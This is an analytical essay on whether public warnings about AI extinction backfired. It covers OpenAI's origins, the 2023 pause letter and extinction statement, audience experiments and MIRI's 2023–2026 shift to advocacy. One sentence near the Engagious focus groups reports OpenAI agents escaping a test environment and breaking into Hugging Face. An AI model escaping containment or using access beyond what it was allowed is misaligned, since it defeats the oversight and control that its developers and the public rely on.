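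Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 and reviewed the results a year and a half into the projects. By then the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. But it had become more worried that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway. It also learned that an official at the National Science Foundation had contacted Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, partly because of the open letter. Russell then pressed for similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals.

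The grants were small, and many ran for three years at around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) notes that some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because of the pressure on budgets, and that this may be partly why few of the projects involved deep learning. DeepMind and OpenAI were using deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data.

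As a rough comparison, Musk committed $10 million to the research programme and gave at least $38 million to OpenAI, according to Roytburg. Some of the OpenAI money also paid for safety research, and the two efforts shared people. Paul Christiano received one of the 2015 grants to study how a system could act as a human operator would have wanted. He later worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop training on human feedback, a safety technique that also made ChatGPT much more useful.

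### From a warning to a race

The acceleration argument has three steps.

1. People who hear that AI could end the world also learn that it may be extremely powerful, and perhaps that it is coming soon.
2. Some of them conclude that they should build it before anyone worse does.
3. Their arrival makes everyone else go faster.

Altman and Musk fit the first two steps well, but they also needed a belief that the warning did not supply. Altman started from the view that nobody could stop AI. A reader who agreed about the danger but thought a treaty could prevent it would have had much less reason to start a laboratory. Campaigners may therefore be less likely to recruit builders if they also argue convincingly that people can stop or slow AI.

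The argument holds even if very few people react this way. Most people who heard the warnings did not found an AI lab, but as with the unilateralist's curse, the result depended on the few who did.

Altman has endorsed a version of the argument. On 3 February 2023 he tweeted that Yudkowsky had "IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to find funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai" (the tweet is reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023, a newsletter). Altman is well placed to know why he started OpenAI, but he may also have meant to taunt Yudkowsky, who dreads AGI and had publicly criticised him two months earlier. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", but he blames the people who launched it.

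The evidence for the third step is more mixed. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. But two laboratories bidding for the same researchers may only move them from one laboratory to the other.

OpenAI's published work probably did more to speed up its rivals. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm to teach simulated bodies to run an obstacle course. An unnamed correspondent had warned Musk in January 2016 that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, at least for recruiting. Two years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy told Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously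 compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance.

People who left OpenAI have also started competing AI companies. Former employees founded Anthropic because they worried about how OpenAI was building AI and wanted to put more weight on safety. Musk left in 2018 and later started xAI.

Even if the warnings sped up AI, they backfired only if the extra speed did more harm than the warnings did good. The main reason to think faster progress is harmful is that it leaves less time for safety research. One counterargument is that AI was coming anyway, and that it is better for people who take extinction seriously to lead the field than for a company that has never thought about it. This has some force, but Altman made the same argument to Musk in 2015, and any new competitor can make it too.

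### Whether the money would have come anyway

Deep learning was already attracting a lot of money before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, and Google and Facebook evidently didn't need the book to persuade them to invest in AI. Thiel thought the field had become too mainstream by late 2012, and Google bought DeepMind months before the book came out. In February 2016 Brockman reported that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year.

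Google and Facebook also had far more computing power than OpenAI. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's laboratories, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used for deep learning, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, about 0.5% of their combined total. If the warnings had led only to OpenAI as it was that summer, they would hardly have changed the pace of AI.

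OpenAI then bet that neural networks would keep improving as it made them larger, and that decision is harder to explain away. *Book review* says that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence, and that DeepMind underestimated the gains from size around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT uses, in 2017, so a larger company would presumably have built something similar eventually, but the company with the most chips was not the first to see how to use them.

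Suppose OpenAI brought products like ChatGPT forward by two years, and there was a 50% chance that somebody would have founded a similar laboratory without the warnings. The warnings would then have brought those products forward by one year on average. Both assumptions are guesses. If the true numbers are six months and 80%, the average is about five weeks.

The case is also weaker evidence about publicity in particular than it first seems. Bostrom's book was philosophy published by a university press, the Puerto Rico meeting was closed to journalists, and Musk traces OpenAI to a private conversation. Musk's tweets and Yudkowsky's blog posts were publicity, and Altman credits Yudkowsky with a large part. But a movement that did only careful research could have given the same people the same idea if they had read it.

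### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

A related charge is that talk of extinction works as advertising for AI companies. It became common again in October 2026, after a young Anthropic researcher's resignation and warning made headlines. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies seeking enormous stock-market valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could wipe out civilisation. Customers may also infer that such technology can handle everyday tasks like their email. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, but thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

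In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. Journalists then treat people inside the companies as the natural experts on the danger. Ball suspects that the industry's leaders have come to believe the myth themselves.

His complaint about expertise is stronger than his claim that the industry imposed the extinction story. Companies may have found the story useful, but they did not invent it. He names Bostrom and Stephen Hawking among those who gave earlier warnings, and neither ran an AI company. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence by the mid-2000s, when hardly anyone had an AGI product to sell.

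Anthropic has come closest to putting extinction in an advertisement. In July 2026 it ran a commercial during a World Cup quarter-final that opened with a burning house. A voice asked who would hit the brakes if necessary, and the picture cut to hundreds of gravestones. The tagline was "There's hope in hard questions". Landymore (2026) reports in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* that Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire, and that a widely shared post mocked the gravestones. Landymore thinks the company was trying to convince viewers that it was the industry's good guys. If so, it was using the danger to sell Anthropic over its rivals rather than to show how capable AI is.

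OpenAI's early emails contain better evidence of this kind of selling, though it was aimed at potential employees. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Recruits facing offers from DeepMind reportedly said that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. A researcher earning $800,000 a year at Facebook was close to joining OpenAI, despite worrying about the large pay cut. A reputation for safety was therefore worth money to OpenAI. But Musk and Altman each drafted an opening for the announcement, and both wrote about benefiting humanity without mentioning extinction, which would be odd if they thought fear was what attracted recruits.

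The usual reply to the charge that extinction warnings are advertising is that they are bad for business. A company that says its product could kill everyone gives politicians a reason to restrict the product and plaintiffs evidence that the company knew of the danger. Musk used even OpenAI's milder promises to benefit humanity as grounds for a lawsuit seeking more than $150 billion. Tobacco companies denied for decades that their products were deadly, presumably because they expected the truth to hurt sales.

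However, an AI that could take over the world would also be useful for office work, whereas cigarettes are no more useful for being dangerous. Regulation may also have benefits for a large company as well as costs, since it can sometimes afford to follow rules that would ruin a small competitor.

The effect Serazio describes doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so proof of sincerity wouldn't answer him. The emails from 2015 suggest that Musk and Altman were worried in private as well as in public, but a frightened founder can still attract investors. An experiment could test the effect by offering potential customers or investors the same product, with and without an extinction warning from its maker, and recording who buys. Share prices are a less useful guide, because a warning could increase sales and still lower the price if investors expected regulation and lawsuits to outweigh the extra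 sales.

Internal documents would reveal more about motives. Marketing staff who wanted to use extinction as a selling point would probably have tested it on audiences, while lawyers who thought it a liability would have advised executives to say less. Lobbying records would also help, because a company that sincerely wants restraint should support binding rules that cost it money. Altman's early record on regulation is mixed. In May 2015 he promised Musk that their project would "aggressively support all regulation", but in June he proposed holding back the letter.

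## The 2023 open letters, and experiments on what extinction warnings do to audiences

In 2015 Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed to put off a public letter about regulating AI until OpenAI was under way. In March 2023 Musk signed a public letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of their largest systems, and in May Altman signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so many people who read about these warnings had already used the kind of system they described. Critics soon replied that talk of extinction was distracting people from the harm AI was already doing. Political scientists have since tested that claim in randomised experiments, and campaigners have run their own tests to find out which warnings work.

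### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked governments for many other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

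The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter does not use the word "extinction". Its four rhetorical questions are about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation.

By the time Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The Future of Life Institute listed Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Prize, first among the prominent signatories. The number of signatories eventually passed 31,000.

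The letter cites twelve works for its claim that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity". Four are books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The papers cover subjects including the labour market, the social harms of language models and whether advanced AI would seek power. One of them, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, is about the harms of large language models that already existed. Nearly all of this was other people's research, so the institute was relying on their credibility. The research supports the claim of danger much better than it supports the proposed remedy, a six-month pause. The letter gives no evidence that six months would be long enough, or that anyone could verify a pause. The institute published policy recommendations three weeks later.

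### Twenty-two words about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is 22 words long, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) points out that the preamble was more than twice that length.

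About 350 people signed the statement at first, according to DailyAI (2023). They included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a newsletter post announcing the statement, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but none from Meta did. Another signatory was Alan Robock, one of the climate scientists who revived research on nuclear winter in 2007.

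The statement cites no research. Its evidence was the list of names, which the center checked by email or personal contact. The center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, so that each expert would know the others were worried and know that the others knew it too. In 2010 the LessWrong critic multifoliaterose had complained that able people avoided the subject because they feared being associated with its advocates. A list headed by Hinton and Bengio addressed that problem directly, which another paper on superintelligence would not have done.

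The statement was also much easier to sign than the March letter, because it did not call for any specific action. People who disagreed about a pause could agree that extinction would be bad and deserved attention. For the same reason, signing it committed nobody to much. Three of the companies whose chief executives signed it were competing to build the technology and continued to do so.

### From Bletchley to Paris

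No pause followed the March letter. *Effective AI Outreach*, a post by an advocate of public campaigning, accepts this but credits the letter with shifting the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming eccentric. It says AI risk then reached the global policy agenda and led to initiatives such as the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

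Politicians began to discuss the subject. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how institutions assess extreme risks, reports that it was raised that year in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence in her annual address to the Parliament. This is good evidence that the sentence reached her, but not that it changed what she did.

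The order of events limits how much of the political response the letters can explain. Altman testified to Congress about AI two weeks before the May statement, so the statement cannot have prompted that hearing. ChatGPT came out before both letters and would have made politicians interested in AI anyway. But a government excited by ChatGPT could have held a summit about jobs or copyright, so the warnings probably did more to determine the subject of the Bletchley summit than to create the interest behind it.

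The letters also seem to have influenced politicians without first stirring up the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found from online search trends that very few people searched for "AI extinction" after the March letter, the May statement or the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. Searches are a crude measure, since someone who has read a newspaper article may not need to look anything up. Still, if the letters had created mass demand for regulation, the search data should have shown some trace of it.

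Official interest in safety did not last. The February 2025 summit in the series, held in Paris, was called the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone, who works on AI policy at a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, suggests several possible reasons for the change, including new governments, other priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. She does not list public fatigue with extinction warnings among them.

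The warnings may still have provoked a reaction. Vance could hardly have dismissed the subject so pointedly if nobody had made it prominent. But the letters backfired only if governments would have cared more about safety in 2025 without them, which seems unlikely. The safety summit that was later renamed might not have existed without the 2023 warnings. The Future of Life Institute's following kept growing after the Paris summit, and its later call for a ban on developing superintelligence has drawn about 134,000 signatures, four times as many as the pause letter.

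### "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday"

The main objection to both texts was that they left out the harm AI was already doing. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday "when AI poses risks today". They called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and "not constructive", and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. A week later the *Washington Post* described extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. That year Bender, whose paper the Future of Life Institute had cited, wrote a *Scientific American* article with Alex Hanna under a title calling for a focus on AI's real harm "over the end-of-humanity hype".

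The present harms the critics describe include biased hiring and lending decisions, misinformation, fake pornography and job losses. Many also say that technology companies benefit when people worry about imaginary future machines instead of the products already on sale.

A House of Lords committee made a milder version of the complaint. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, and noted that there might be no early warning of one. The article goes further and objects that wealthy countries choose which risk counts as the most important. One co-author has described the extinction framing as "minimizing future suffering while remaining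 ignorant of actual suffering", and the article cites misinformation campaigns that had already taken place in Kenya.

This criticism doesn't fit the March letter well, because two of its four questions were about propaganda and jobs. It fits the May statement better, since extinction is the only harm from AI that the statement names. But in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote that governments should confront extinction "as we grapple with immediate AI risks", and named malicious use and misinformation among them.

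An experiment can test whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or jobs, but some critics worry more about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites one such argument, by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms already documented.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

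Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the best test of the claim about individuals. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

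The researchers took real news headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing quality would not affect the results. One group saw five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

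The authors registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the authors also report *p*-values adjusted for the number of tests. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings, compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
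|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
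| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised people's worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If anything, they made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

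One result gives some evidence that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly misses significance after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check this, and the drop did not recur. Based on the unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45, the 95% interval for the third experiment's estimate should run from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points. There could be a distracting effect of that size, but it would be too small to explain the strength of the critics' language.

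These ratings also let participants give high scores to both extinction and bias without having to choose between them, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank harms and offered them a petition for responsible AI. These measures come closer to a real choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings.

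Hoes summarized the findings in a University of Zurich press release, saying that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. That is a fair reading, but the House of Lords committee was worried about policymakers. Testing its concern would require counting parliamentary hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after 2023, and estimating what those figures would have been without the letters.

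### Before and after a video

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that wants more public awareness of these risks, had already begun to measure whether media coverage increases it. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the group's first study, by Alexia Georgiadis, which used ten surveys of 50 people each. The American and Dutch participants named three events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then watched a video or read an article and answered again. The material included a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking and a video by the YouTube star PewDiePie.

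On average across the ten items, 40% of participants mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up their list, with a range of 26% to 64%. The average estimate of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did better than articles.

In a follow-up in April 2023, just after the pause letter, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Awareness rose in 52% of those who saw an item from *The Economist* and in about 30% of those who saw either of two items from Fox News. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The group suggested that reputable outlets have more effect, since over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, while under two-thirds had some trust in Fox.

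Its own numbers make that doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the estimated chance of extinction the most, by 11 percentage points, but another article in *Time* raised it by only about 4, one of the smallest increases. The Fox video raised it by about 8. With 50 people per item, *The Economist*'s lead over CNN in the awareness measure is a difference of two people.

A more basic problem is that the design had no control group. If a researcher asks people what might end the world, shows them a film about AI ending it, and asks again, some will mention AI because they have changed their minds. Others will mention it because the film reminded them of it or because they can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. A comparison group that watched something else and answered the same questions twice would at least show how much answers change without the film.

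The scoring is another problem. A commenter on the first study noticed that the researchers counted a rise as an effect and a fall as no effect. If a third of participants moved AI up at random, a third moved it down and a third did not change, the score would be 33% even though the video had done nothing. The average change in estimates does not have this flaw, and it rose for every item in the follow-up. Another commenter warned that people recruited through Prolific, the survey platform the group used, are unusually liberal and educated. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific, but balanced their samples for ideology.

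The answers people gave before seeing anything may be the more useful part of the data. The share of participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction without prompting rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The group calls this growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%. The group suggests ChatGPT as the reason, but the pause letter also came out between the two surveys, and its effect can't be separated from ChatGPT's using these figures.

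*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the survey from the Harvard book talk in March 2026, has the same weakness, and Nate Soares of MIRI, who gave the talk, was one of its two authors. Its 89 respondents raised their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people are too few to show that experts reacted against the talk, but there is no sign that it persuaded them.

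### Extinction compared with other warnings

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation, in which 1,200 Americans read a fearful article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The fearful article increased perceived risk and support for a six-month pause the most. Among its readers, 9% gave extinction risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group.

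But readers found the fearful article less credible, which cancelled part of its effect. The hopeful article, which described promising ways to reduce the risk, had the highest average support for a federal AI regulator, apparently because it left readers thinking that regulation could work. Support was higher for all three articles than in the control group, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Johanna urges caution about the results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article of each kind, so the fearful one may have lost credibility because of wording unrelated to fear.

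In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about extinction with messages on other subjects. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly selected messages, and chose the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

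This method is useful because it forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly. But one message must rank last even if they all work. Suppose every message makes people more willing to sign a petition, the jobs message by six percentage points and the extinction message by four. The extinction message would lose nearly every comparison, but a campaign based on it would still be worth running if nobody else was going to run the jobs campaign. The ranking cannot show a backfire because the researchers never compared any message with no message at all.

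Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and their results depend on the writing as well as the theme. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one odd message about a chatbot that "was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". A better-written warning about extinction might also have done better. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which readers found stories about groups of victims more vivid than stories about identifiable individuals, and this accounted for the difference in how concerned they became.

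Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, avoided some of these problems by giving different people different messages. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described experiments with eight conditions that would measure both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the results of the British trial of 3,467 adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

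An index like this shows the order of the messages better than the distances between them. If the top message scores 100 by construction, a score of 14 could mean a large or a small gap in signatures. The two studies also differ on jobs, which came first in the American test and well behind the environment in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment among their six themes, so the difference may be due more to the choice of themes than to the countries. Extinction came last in both studies, even though they used different methods in different countries, and this is the strongest evidence that it is a weak way to get the general public to act.

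Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness to people's tendencies to push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that affect their own lives. Other research supports all three tendencies, but the message test did not examine whether any of them caused the result. A simpler explanation is that many people do not believe the claim.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 support that explanation. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on groups run by the firm Engagious, in which participants turned a dial to record their reactions to each line of a script as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced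 these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other things between the rounds. For instance, the August script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The contrast is still relevant to the May 2023 statement, which offered no evidence except the names of its signatories. Two of the three men in the July script had signed it. Famous names may reassure a hesitant professor but do little to persuade a conservative voter who distrusts technology executives.

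Engagious also found that people supported six safety measures, such as a way to switch AI off in a crisis and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign for those measures may not need to persuade the public that AI poses an extinction risk. A campaign to stop the development of superintelligence would presumably need to, because worries about jobs or electricity bills are much weaker reasons to stop it.

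### Readers who are not in the sample

None of these researchers reports following up with participants weeks later. The Observatory noted that about half of such effects persisted in earlier research on other subjects. If the same is true here, the average rise of 6.8 points in its first study would shrink to 3.4.

Participants also heard only one side. Newspaper readers could find a columnist calling the May 2023 statement hype, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw five headlines that all agreed. Engagious did test an optimistic script, and its groups did not believe many of the promises about health, food and growth. But a firm looking for arguments in favour of safety wrote or chose that script, and an AI company with a large advertising budget could probably find a more persuasive one. A stronger experiment would pair a warning with a professional reply and question participants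 again a month later.

Some of the most important effects would not appear even then, because they depend on very few people. If one person in 10,000 would react to a warning by founding an AI laboratory, as Musk and Altman did, a group of 1,200 participants would have only about an 11% chance of including such a person, and that person's answers would barely change the average. The same is true of a brilliant student who avoids the subject because of a headline, or a future donor who is persuaded by one.

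Specialists and politicians differ from the general public. Robert Ettinger's and Eric Drexler's scientific critics thought that agreeing with them could damage their own professional standing. Ordinary readers have no such standing to lose by agreeing with a warning about AI. Politicians may respond to a message that doesn't move the public. The essay that reported Social Change Lab's result also describes how three people at ControlAI, a campaign group, used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public. A parliamentarian in a meeting can ask questions, check who else has signed and consult an adviser, none of which a survey participant can do. Some of the parliamentarians may have signed for other reasons, and nobody assigned them to the meetings at random.

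## MIRI's turn from research to public communication, 2023 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cut back its outreach in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics, then reversed those priorities in 2023. It still believed that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. But it no longer expected researchers to learn how to build one safely in time, so it set out to persuade governments to stop anyone from building one.

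### Why MIRI lost hope in research

MIRI had worked mainly on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. In 2017 it started a programme that relied more on engineering than its earlier, mathematical work had. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed, and MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around then. On 1 April 2022 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, but Yudkowsky wrote in it that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard".

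Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, made a more sober version of the argument to a United States Senate forum that December, writing that humanity was "nowhere near" solving alignment and that success might take generations of work. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median guess was that human-level AI was nine years away. If both estimates are right, alignment can't be solved before human-level AI arrives unless somebody slows AI down. People who think alignment needs only another decade of work, or that AI will speed up the work, have much less reason to give up on research.

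MIRI had also become more hopeful about governments, because the public conversation about AI had shifted during 2023. It credited much of the shift to ChatGPT, public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the one-sentence statement on extinction. The response to an article Yudkowsky wrote for *TIME* that March was also encouraging. He had refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought a six-month pause asked for too little. In the article, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Harlan Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, reports that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to the Senate forum, which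 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

This was weak evidence that governments could be persuaded. The page views included people who came to mock, and ChatGPT and the pause letter had already made AI a popular subject. However, in the Existential Risk Observatory's small, uncontrolled test, the article raised readers' estimates of extinction risk more than any other item, so it doesn't seem to have put most of them off. MIRI thought a political solution was very unlikely, but that its other plans were even less likely to work.

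One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at politics. They thought MIRI could do more good over the next one to three years by giving regulators, scientific advisers and AI companies stronger technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, than by taking philosophical arguments to the public.

### The strategy of May 2024

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out the new approach in May 2024. MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, and it aimed to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. It expected ordinary legislation to be "ground down into ineffective compromises", and thought politicians would resist such compromises only if they understood that the technology would kill them and their children.

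Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, save up credibility and avoid looking weird. She gave three reasons for refusing.

- Many groups were already bargaining and building coalitions. Many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so hardly anyone was making the full argument openly.
- Audiences had grown numb to political language and knew when someone was manipulating them.
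- The demand was so large that only the full message could motivate people to meet it.

She accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while, but thought it would keep a reputation for straight talk.

MIRI's main audience was politicians and their staff. It also wanted to reach politicians' advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and the general public, since elected politicians want to please voters. It still planned to talk to very technical people, partly because they were best able to find mistakes in its arguments, but it did not expect to convince a large majority of AI experts and did not think it had to. Eric Drexler had lost the support of chemists and then federal funding. MIRI was in a better position because by 2024 Hinton and Bengio had already made the general warning scientifically respectable.

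Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as books, explainers and the website, should stay useful for years. Wave content, such as interviews and social media posts, follows the news. Someone might hear a MIRI speaker on a talk show, look up the website, read a book and then follow MIRI on social media, where new posts would keep reminding them of the subject. MIRI decided to build the rock content first, because people who became curious after an interview needed something good to read.

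The strategy also included a more modest request that governments and companies build an "off-switch", the legal and technical capacity to halt dangerous AI projects if they later decided to. A politician could support that without believing that AI will kill everyone.

MIRI ruled out investing in protests, which it thought other groups did better. It also said it was not trying to make Yudkowsky more famous, because he was already short of time and energy, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

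### Staff and spending

MIRI's staff changed much more than its total spending. Rob Bensinger had handled most of its communications alone since 2014. Duleba joined him in September 2023, and Howe, in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, describes three more hires by the end of April 2024. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported about seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. A new technical governance team, which studies how governments could monitor and enforce a halt, began with two people in spring 2024 and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year.

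| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Alignment research, with MIRI's largest team |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Reconsidering its strategy |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (estimated) | Publishing and promoting a book |
| 2026 | $8 million (projected) | Communications and governance |

MIRI spent $6.51 million in 2024, according to its tax filings, which was more than projected. Even so, it spent less on its public campaign in 2025 than it had spent in 2020, when it was mainly a research institute. MIRI was replacing research with public communication.

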